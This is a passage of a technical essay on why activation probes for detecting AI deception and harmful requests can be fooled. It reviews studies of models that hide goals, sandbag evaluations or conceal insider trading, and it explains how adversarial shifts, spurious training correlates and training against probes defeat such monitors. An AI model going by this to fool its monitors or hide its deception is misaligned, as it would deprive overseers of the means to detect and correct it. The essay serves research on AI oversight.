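# Non-robust features as an explanation for why activation probes are fooled

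## How activation probes work and how they are fooled

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to score some property, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model's answer is deceptive. Probes are appealing because a model's text can leave out what an overseer needs to know. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026) gives the example of a model that has a secret goal and always denies it, so its outputs may contain no evidence of the goal. But the team argues that keeping up a false story across many situations probably requires the model to represent the truth internally, where a probe could detect it. Probes also need little extra computation, since they reuse computations the model already performs. Google already uses them against misuse in its public Gemini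 models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

A probe with near-perfect results on test data can still give a deceptive answer a low score elsewhere. When that happens, what was the probe detecting in the cases it got right? The answer determines what kind of repair could work.

### From an activation to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a running vector of numbers for that token, called the residual stream. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the residual stream at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token by itself.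 The value of the residual stream for one token at one layer is the activation, written h, which has several thousand entries in current models.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. The score is w·h + b, where w is the list of weights. One can picture w as a direction in the space of activations: the score measures how far h lies along it and ignores everything at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to find w, turns the score into a probability. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the standard form,

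P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b),

where y = 1 means "deceptive" and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training searches for the w and b that make the labels of the training examples most probable. Nothing in that search depends on why a given w works.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well it ranks new examples. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

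AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but a little misleading for judging monitors, since a monitor has to either raise an alarm or not. Many studies therefore also fix a false positive rate. They set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless examples exceed it, then report recall, the share of harmful examples that exceed it. Even a 1% rate can produce a lot of false alarms. If a monitor covers a million conversations and a hundred of them are deceptive, about ten thousand honest conversations will set off the alarm. Even with perfect recall, reviewers would get about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

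### A deception probe, built step by step

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a probe trained on very simple data can detect realistic deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Several later studies have reconstructed this probe.

Each factual statement in the training data appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply instead of having the model generate it, so the two copies differ only in the instruction. They then discard the last five tokens of the reply. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a statement cut off at "The blue whale is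 the…" is not yet true or false, so the probe has to use whatever trace the instruction left in the activations instead of the statement's truth. For each remaining token, the researchers record h at one layer, label it honest or deceptive according to the instruction, and fit a logistic regression to the labelled data. To score a new response, they apply the probe to each token and combine the scores into one number.

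The label in this recipe is "came after the deceptive instruction", which is only a stand-in for deception and is fairly easy to learn. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They normally used the earliest layer with the best AUROC on held-out training data, which for this probe would have been layer 4, near the bottom of the network. Instead, they followed the original study and chose the layer by performance on a separate set of deceptive role-plays, which gave layer 22. The early layers are evidently enough to tell the two instructions apart, so success at that task is weak evidence that a probe has found deception.

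The wording of the instructions also strongly affects a probe's performance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, while varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. When they repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%.

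Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in situations unlike its training data. In one, the model acts as a trading agent that uses an insider tip and conceals it. In another, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation by pretending to have forgotten dangerous knowledge. They also trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios instead of the paired instructions. AUROC on the evaluation sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses with the threshold set at a 1% false positive rate.

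These figures are impressive for a weighted sum. But the 1% false alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so the rate could be higher on honest answers about deception. The researchers found that the probe sometimes fired on such answers when deception was only the topic and there was no intent to deceive. They concluded that probes look promising for future monitoring, but that current performance is insufficient as a robust defence.

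Probes have since grown larger. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether they contain a statement that the model believes to be false. They trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts, including a small transformer that takes in many tokens and layers at once, and tested them on agents with a hidden side task, such as sabotage during a coding job. On one suite of such scenarios, their best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The lead could be much larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the agent where the gap was widest, their best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that should be flagged than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model.

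The same group also tested a probe on two fine-tuned models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, and yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. Vocabulary and tone cannot explain that result, so the probe must have used something internal to the models, though it is harder to say exactly what. The group warn that false positives may be a problem in real deployments, and that a probe may detect nothing if the model's scheming persona is not active.

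### Three ways of failing

A probe that has passed its tests can fail later because the inputs have changed, the model has changed, or something has optimised against the probe.

The most familiar failures come from changed inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that existing kinds of probe generalised poorly from short to long contexts, and that broad generalisation required both new designs and more varied training data. Probes trained using honest and deceptive instructions can also fail. On Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.374 for this method on one set of lies told under pressure, which is worse than guessing.

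A probe can also fail because the model changes, even if the inputs don't. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusal, froze the probes, and then updated the models in twelve ways. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. AUROC also understates the practical loss. Across all the updates, the median probe for high-stakes situations lost 0.014 in AUROC but almost 12 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate.

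New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but had shifted away from the old direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Standard probes dropped 8.1 points on one model after it was fine-tuned on just 256 examples, while quantisation alone caused no comparable loss.

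Optimising against a probe can lower the probe's score while the behaviour it is meant to detect persists. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents this for a probe that stays fixed.

### When is a direction faithful?

These failures may occur because the probe's direction never tracked deception, but Duan's results show that a probe can also fail when its direction was good for the model it was fitted on. To distinguish these cases, we can ask whether the direction is faithful, meaning that it tracks the concept itself rather than a correlate. A correlate is a property, such as tone or typical vocabulary, that accompanies the concept in the training data.

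Belinkov's review of the early literature, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), pointed out that an accurate probe shows a correlation between the activations and a property, but not whether the model uses that property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also distinguishes between information that can be decoded from activations and information that plays a part in the computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes can succeed even on activations with no causal connection to the output.

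A probe can seem to detect a concept that the activations don't represent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) used activations that lacked the concept's feature but contained another feature. When the concept and the other feature were uncorrelated in the data, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, as it should. As the correlation grew, accuracy rose.

Researchers therefore test a direction in two further ways. To test transfer, they apply the probe to new settings in which the usual correlates are absent or reversed. A direction that tracks deception should still work there. To test causal effect, they use a form of steering, in which they add the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes as the concept would predict. If adding a "truth" direction makes the model treat false statements as true, the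 direction has some connection with what the model itself uses.

The causal test needs controls because pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will disturb its behavior. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that produce equal side effects, measured by how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text. Other studies compare a direction's effect with that of random directions.

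Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran both tests in *The Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on simple true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and applied them to statements about the meaning of Spanish words. For the causal test, they shifted the model's activations on a Spanish-word statement along the probe's direction and measured how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement as true as confidently as it labels true statements, or the reverse.

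In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for turning true into false. The mean difference, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, scored 0.77 and 0.90. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a direction can transfer and still have hardly any causal effect. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap mostly disappeared (0.55 and 0.99 against 0.58 and 0.89), so it is not a fixed property of the two methods.

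Marks and Tegmark also found the opposite combination when they trained a probe on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, a distinction unrelated to truth. The probe did worse than chance on data where true statements tend to be improbable, but its mean-difference direction still changed the smaller model's answers, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54. This result calls for caution because the causal test used the Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood are very strongly correlated (0.95).

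Newer work finds the same gap between detection and causal effect, though not for every concept. In three recent models, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best detector of truthfulness moved the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but the best detector of sentiment steered about as well as the mean difference. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied how a small model handles questions about invented places and people. A probe distinguished the invented from the real perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but adding the mean difference made the model refuse less and fabricate more, so the mean difference doesn't guarantee control either.

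Deception probes sometimes pass the causal test. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained a probe in much the same way as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then steered the open model QwQ-32B along the probe's direction. On harmful-sounding maths problems that the model could solve, steering could lower the share of deliberately wrong answers to 5% or raise it to 96%.

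A probe may detect the right thing even if the property it detects has only a weak causal effect on the model's behavior, just as a thermometer can be accurate even though pushing its needle does not warm the room. But a weak effect removes one reason to trust the probe. If the model does not rely on the property, the property could disappear while the deception continues.

There are three competing explanations for why a direction is not faithful. The first comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. On this view, probes rely on non-robust features, which predict the label but stop predicting it, or predict the opposite, after modest changes to the input. The second is that deception happened to coincide with a tone, a vocabulary or an instruction in the training data, and the probe learned that instead. The third is that the model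 may store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a probe for one also picks up others.

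## The view that probes rely on predictive but fragile features

Training rewards a probe only for separating labelled examples. Suppose a model's activations contain one clear signal of deception and a hundred faint signals that tend to accompany it. Training will use whatever combination separates the examples best, and that may consist mostly of the faint signals. These also hold on new data from the same source, so the probe does well on tests drawn from that source, and training on more of the same data will not remove its reliance on them. But each faint signal is so slight that a modest change to the activation can reverse it, and a change that reverses all of them together reverses the probe's classification. If this is why probes fail, fitting them more carefully will not help, and training would have to penalise the use of fragile signals.

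The argument began with image classifiers, which can misjudge a picture after changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these errors occur because the classifiers are sensitive to patterns that do predict the right answer. Many researchers had previously attributed the errors to statistical flukes or to the large number of dimensions in an image.

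### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions use two classes, with a label y that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. For convenience they scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over the data, they distinguish:

- **Useful features.** A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ. In words, f tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1.
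- **Robustly useful features.** A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over every change δ in a stated perturbation set. The feature still agrees with the label on average after an adversary has picked the worst allowed change for each input.
- **Useful, non-robust features.** These are ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but they are not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The adversary can turn their agreement with the label into disagreement.

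Under these definitions, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and the perturbation set, not on what the feature means. The researcher chooses the perturbation set, which for images usually contains all changes below some small size.

Ordinary training minimizes a loss that any useful feature can lower, robust or not, so it doesn't inherently favor robust features. It can even favor non-robust ones. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, on a certain kind of structured data, a neural network trained by ordinary gradient descent learns mainly the non-robust feature.

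### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment to show that non-robust features exist in real data. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they then picked a target class and altered the image very slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They saved the altered image with the target class as its label, so a person looking at the new training set would see, for example, an ordinary cat labelled "dog".

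They built two versions of the training set, one with random target classes and one where a fixed rule chose the target from the true class, so that every cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new classifier from scratch on each version and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
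|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The result for fixed labels is stronger evidence because the visible content there points to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned to label things that look like cats as dogs would get nearly every ordinary cat wrong. To reach 43.7%, the new classifier must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps with unaltered photographs.

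Robust features might also explain the result from the random version, because the alterations might shift them slightly towards the target class and the new classifier might learn from that shift. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on robust features only. After training on the random version, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so part of that result does come from robust features. After training on the fixed version, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the test gives no sign that robust features explain the fixed-version result.

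The effect also replicates, though its size varies. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels and 33.4% with fixed labels.

### From an image to an activation

The definitions carry over to a linear probe if we replace the image x with an activation h. The feature is the probe's score w·h, centered at 0 and divided by its standard deviation s. The perturbation set can be all shifts of the activation up to some length ε.

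For features of this kind, the worst case has a simple formula. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived it for linear features in general. A shift δ changes the probe's score by w·δ. Among all shifts of length ε, the most damaging one runs straight along w, against the label, and it moves the score by ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Dividing by s puts this on the same scale as the feature:

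robust usefulness = E[y·f(h)] − ε‖w‖/s.

The term E[y·f(h)] is the probe's usefulness. If the two classes are equally common, it equals the correlation between score and label. ε is the adversary's budget. The ratio ‖w‖/s measures the fragility of the probe's direction, and its inverse, s/‖w‖, measures how widely the activations spread along that direction. Rescaling w does not change either ratio, since it scales ‖w‖ and s by the same factor.

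Suppose two probes both have a correlation of 0.9 with the label, and an adversary can shift the activation by a length of 1. If activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the first probe's direction and 0.8 along the second's, the first probe's robust usefulness is 0.9 − 1/2 = 0.4 and the second's is 0.9 − 1/0.8 = −0.35. The two probes would look equally good on ordinary test data. A direction is fragile when it separates the classes reliably but only by a small distance.

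The formula concerns the worst shift. By contrast, a random shift in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so it hardly moves the score. This fits the finding of *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) that the small numerical differences between ways of running a model are harmless to probes that read the prompt, since those differences have no systematic direction. A probe's good performance under noise is therefore weak evidence against its reliance on fragile features.

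### A hundred faint signals and one concept

An example adapted from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how a probe can be nearly perfectly accurate while relying almost entirely on fragile features. In the example, an activation has 101 coordinates. The first represents the concept, is either +1 or −1, and matches the label 90% of the time. The other 100 are independent of each other given the label, and each has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

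Each of the 100 features alone has the same sign as the label only about 62% of the time. Averaging them leaves the mean at 0.3 times the label and shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√100 = 0.1. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

An adversary who can shift every coordinate by up to 0.6 can move each of the 100 against the label, changing their mean from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label. Their average is then three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A probe that uses only the concept coordinate keeps its 90% accuracy, because a shift of 0.6 can't change the sign of +1 or −1.

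With unlimited examples of such data, logistic regression would give the concept coordinate a weight of about 2.2 and each of the others a weight of 0.6. The concept has the largest single weight, but it contributes 2.2 to the score while the other hundred coordinates together contribute about 18. Adding the concept to the average of the other hundred raises accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who inspected the weights could easily conclude that the probe had found the concept, but the adversary would still defeat the probe almost every time.

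Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every classifier in this setting. With these numbers, accuracy under attack can be at most nine times the error rate on ordinary examples. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 9% accuracy under attack. At 90% ordinary accuracy, the limit is 90%, which the probe using only the concept reaches.

The result of this example depends on how we limit the adversary. The adversary could shift every coordinate by up to 0.6, for a total length of about 6. (For this kind of limit, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the length of w in Goh's formula.) If we instead limit the total length of the shift to slightly more than 1, the concept coordinate becomes the more fragile feature. The adversary can flip its sign every time by putting the whole shift there, while the average of the other hundred coordinates stays right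 in almost 98% of cases. So the same feature can be fragile under one perturbation set and robust under another, and a robust feature is not necessarily the concept.

### What to expect of probes if the view is right

On this view, a probe could be very accurate on data resembling its training set even though the concept makes almost no difference to its score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a near-perfect AUROC for their deception probe, which shows that the score was a very useful feature on their evaluation sets but leaves open whether it was a robust one. This expectation can't support the view alone, because it also follows from any account on which probes learn something other than the concept.

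The view also implies that a shift that fools one probe should fool another trained separately. If fragile signals are part of the data, two probes trained on different samples will both learn them. Tsipras and colleagues drew this conclusion from their example, and Ilyas and colleagues found support for it in images. They trained five network designs on the altered images with fixed labels. The designs that learned most from those images were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

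Testing this on linear probes requires training them on separate samples. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given dataset, so two probes fitted to the same activations are identical and will fail together. Even then, both samples may share an accidental link between deception and, say, a certain tone, which would also make the probes fail together without any small adversarial shift.

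Third, we should expect greater robustness to lower accuracy. In the example with 101 coordinates, accuracy falls from 99.9% to 90% when the classifier is made to withstand the attack. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, training against adversarial examples raised accuracy under a standard attack from 0.7% to 61.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

If a robust probe were as accurate as an ordinary one, that would be only mild evidence against the view. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training can raise accuracy on ordinary inputs when training examples are few, but lower it as the data grow. Researchers often train probes on small datasets, where this loss of accuracy may not appear. Ilyas and colleagues also describe cases where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still produces a fragile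 one.

### Are the fragile features real?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a feature that helps only in one kind of training may be a quirk of that training. Ilyas and colleagues had used only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in their experiments, so Li and colleagues asked whether the same features would help networks that learn from images without labels.

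They made one set of images containing mainly the features of a robust classifier and another containing mainly the features of an ordinary, non-robust one. On each set they trained networks in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to what the unlabelled methods had learned, and divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images, so a ratio of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy.

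In the worst of the four, the non-robust features had a ratio of 0.307 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.791 for the robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, the ratios were 0.134 and 0.672. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

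This objection does little to reassure an overseer who relies on a probe, because a probe learns from labels, and a shortcut that works only with labels is enough to make it fragile. The objection matters more for understanding what the fragile features are. If they are useful only to a classifier trained on labels, we shouldn't expect the language model to use them, and moving activations along the probe's direction should have little effect on the model's behaviour. That would fit the probes that detect a concept well but steer badly. However, the comparison is loose, because the networks in these experiments extracted their features from raw pixels, while a linear probe can only add up quantities that the language model has already computed as part of its normal processing.

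In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggested that many fragile features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. This is a middle position between treating fragile features as independent signals and treating them as meaningless shortcuts. To test their suggestion, they trained classifiers on altered images with wrong labels, so that only non-robust features were helpful, and then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at or below chance.

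With the stricter, fixed labels, the classifiers scored 22 to 24% on rebuilt images from nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. On CIFAR-10 they scored 11 to 14%, where chance is 10%. The ImageNet result is fairly convincing, but the CIFAR-10 result is much less so. If something similar is true of activations, a fragile probe may still respond to part of the concept, and the contrast between "fragile" and "faithful" is less sharp than the example with 101 coordinates suggests.

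Goh described another way a feature can be both predictive and fragile. Adding a fragile, useless direction to a robust, useful one can produce a feature that still predicts the label but counts as non-robust, even though all its predictive power comes from the robust part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this case, but replied that it can't explain their experiment, since a new classifier would learn nothing from a flipped useless component. A probe, however, might find the right direction and be easy to fool only because it also picked up interference, for instance from other features whose representations in the model overlap with the concept's.

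### Adversarial examples that use no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that seem to involve no predictive feature. He searched for changes to an image that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. These changes fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a fresh classifier 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a fresh classifier when the changes were made in the standard way. When he repeated the experiment with fixed wrong labels using his own examples, a classifier trained on them got 2.5% of ordinary images right, against 23.7% with standard examples.

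Crawford and colleagues measured how common such cases are when nobody sets out to create them. They attacked one classifier and checked whether the change to the image also moved the average output of four others that differed only in their random start. On their scale, a value near 1 means that the change moved this average about as much as replacing an ordinary image from one class with one from the other. A value near 0 means that the change exploited a flaw specific to the attacked classifier, and they call these cases adversarial bugs.

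Whether attacks exploit bugs or predictive features depends heavily on how much they can change each pixel. When each pixel could move by only 1 step out of 255, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 steps, and 0.2% at 8 steps. So bugs explain much of the weakest attacks' success, while predictive features explain nearly all of the success of stronger attacks.

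Ilyas and his co-authors had never denied that bugs exist. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to critics that they claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so removing bugs will not remove adversarial examples. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples neither transfer nor teach a new classifier, as one would expect if transfer comes from shared features. This seems right, but it makes the claim more modest. Fooling a classifier with a small change is not enough to show that it relied on a fragile feature.

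Crawford and colleagues also answered another argument from Li and colleagues. Ordinary training on images rebuilt from a robust classifier's features produces a classifier much less robust than the original, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that fragile features are only part of the explanation. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the gap, with 2.0% accuracy under attack for the new classifier and 61.6% for the original. But over 90% of the successful attacks on the new classifier scored above 0.10 on their scale, so most of them exploited predictive features. The network had apparently formed fragile features again from images meant to exclude them.

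Crawford and colleagues connect bugs in image classifiers with sharp bends in the surface the classifier learns. A linear probe has no bends, but it can have something like a bug if it puts weight on noise. With 500 training activations in 4,000 dimensions, for example, there are at least 3,500 directions along which the training data do not vary. Weight in those directions changes no training score, but it makes w longer, which makes the probe easier to attack. A penalty on large weights removes most of this weight. Refitting the probe on a fresh sample gives a rough test of what is left. A shift that fools the old probe but not the new one has probably exploited noise.

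### Which steps are analogy

The definitions and Goh's formula apply exactly to linear probes, because a probe's score is a linear feature of the activation. But the example with 101 coordinates only shows what could happen. Experiments on photographs can't show whether a language model's activations contain many faint signals of deception that a probe adds up.

The experiment with wrong labels doesn't carry over well to probes either. The most efficient way to fool a linear probe is to shift activations along w. A second probe trained on the shifted activations could learn w from the shifts alone, so its success would be weak evidence about whether w was a faint correlate of the concept or the concept itself.

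The idea of a small change is even harder to transfer from images to activations. A change to an image is small if people can't see it. Activations have no equivalent test, and a change that looks trivial in the text can be large inside the model. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that hitting a neighbouring key on the keyboard rotates the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average without much changing its length, which is a shift of roughly 70 to 95% of that length. Conversely, a small shift that fools a probe in theory may not correspond to any text a user could type.

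The same study shows why a fooled probe may not be relying on predictive but fragile features. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Ordinary typing errors, which changed 3.3 characters on average, cut the probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Adding such errors to the training data still left a loss of 3.7 percentage points. Reading the activation a few tokens later, after a short fixed piece of text, left a loss of only 0.6 points, so much of the original loss evidently came from which token the probe read.

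Some changes to the input do not disturb probes. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested input changes designed to disrupt a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate features. Linear probes trained on the same models' activations still detected the concept about as well as before. The attacks did not target the probes, so they provide little evidence about the worst case, but they count against the idea that any clever change breaks a probe.

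The link between robustness and meaning depends on human vision. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust image classifiers respond to patterns that make more sense to people. They attribute this to training the classifiers to ignore a set of perturbations that people also ignore, which makes the classifiers more like human viewers. People have no comparable sense of which shifts in an activation leave deception unchanged. The set of all shifts up to length ε is mathematically convenient, but it isn't based on any knowledge of the concept.

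## The view that probes learn accidents of their training data

The two sets of activations that a probe learns to separate may differ in ways unrelated to deception. If every deceptive example happens to be a role-play and every honest one an ordinary chat, a probe that detects only role-play will get a perfect score on those examples but miss lies told outside a role-play.

Such a correlate need not be fragile. We can call a correlate fragile if a small shift of the activation reverses it, and sturdy if it survives every such shift. A model that is playing a character has to take the character into account in nearly every sentence, so it may represent the role-play very strongly. Suppose role-play moves the activation by 10 units along some direction and deception moves it by only 2 along another. No shift of length 1 can hide the role-play, so by Goh's formula the role-play direction is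 more robust. A sturdy correlate makes the probe fail only when the correlate is absent or reversed in deployment.

Such correlates are easy to introduce by accident. Von Klinski and colleagues collected honest answers under a standard assistant prompt and false answers under prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther," so the system prompt alone predicted every label. The same is true of several published training sets for lie detectors. When the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt, several probes that had scored well did much worse.

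Even falsehood only correlates with deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A perfect detector of false statements could miss this kind of deception.

### A perfectly encoded concept is not enough

A probe can use features that correlate with a concept even when the concept itself is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. In their setup, which they made as favorable to the probe as they could, the concept's features and all other features occupy separate coordinates, and the concept's features alone classify every training example correctly. They also assumed that the other features separate the two classes on the hardest examples, meaning those closest to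 the boundary of a "clean" probe that uses only the concept's features.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers. When many probes separate the classes perfectly, the max-margin probe is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training example. The proof is relevant to ordinary probes because, under mild conditions, logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data approaches the max-margin solution.

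The argument starts with the clean probe, tilted by a small angle θ towards another feature, such as a formal tone, with its length unchanged.

1. The weight on the concept shrinks by a factor of cos θ, which is a loss of about θ²/2. The weight on tone grows from zero to about θ. For a small enough angle, θ is much larger than θ²/2.
2. On the hardest examples, tone agrees with the label, so the added weight moves them away from the boundary by more than the lost weight moves them towards it.
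3. On the other examples, tone may disagree with the label and move them closer. But they started with room to spare, and a small enough tilt doesn't use it up.
4. The nearest example is now farther from the boundary than before, so the clean probe can't have been the max-margin probe.

This example uses two coordinates, one for deception and one for formal tone. The training set has equal numbers of four kinds of answer. The last two columns give the distance from the boundary, which is negative on the wrong side.

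| Answer | Deception | Formal tone | Clean probe | Max-margin probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle lie | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Blatant lie | 4 | −1 | 4 | 2.12 |
| Evasive but honest | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Plainly honest | −4 | 1 | 4 | 2.12 |
| New: subtle lie, very casual | 1 | −2 | 1 | −0.71 |

The max-margin probe weights tone and deception equally, and it classifies the new lie as honest. Half the lies and half the honest answers in the training set are formal. A researcher who checked whether tone was balanced would find nothing wrong, because the imbalance is only among the hard cases.

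The fix also has to involve the hardest examples. If we add subtle lies in a casual tone (1, −1) and evasive honest answers in a formal one (−1, 1), the max-margin probe goes back to using deception alone. Kumar and colleagues also proved more generally that when the concept's feature is a single number, the max-margin probe uses other features only if they separate the classes on the hardest examples. A mean-difference probe would not have used tone on the original data, since the average tone is the same in both classes, but it picks up any correlate whose average differs.

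An example's distance from the boundary is also the length of the smallest shift that can change its classification. An adversary can fool the clean probe on a subtle lie with a shift of just over 1, but needs a shift of more than 1.41 to fool the max-margin probe. So the max-margin probe, which relies on an accident of the data, is harder to fool with small shifts, the opposite of what we would expect from the account based on fragile features.

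In real activations, features don't each have their own coordinate, and a penalty on large weights keeps logistic regression from reaching the max-margin solution. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions, mostly on RoBERTa, an older language model. They used a method that trains a probe for an unwanted concept, deletes the probe's direction from the activations, and repeats. In one experiment, the concept was the presence of words like "never" and "nobody", and the main task was to say whether one sentence contradicts another. They started with a main-task classifier that ignored the negation words. If the probes had used only the concept, deleting their directions would not have harmed this classifier.

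Its accuracy fell to guessing whenever the two labels were correlated in the probe's training data, but not when they were uncorrelated. This contrast suggests that the probes' directions contained a good deal of information about the main task as well as the concept. The drop alone would be less convincing, because deleting enough directions eventually destroys any information.

### What control tasks can rule out

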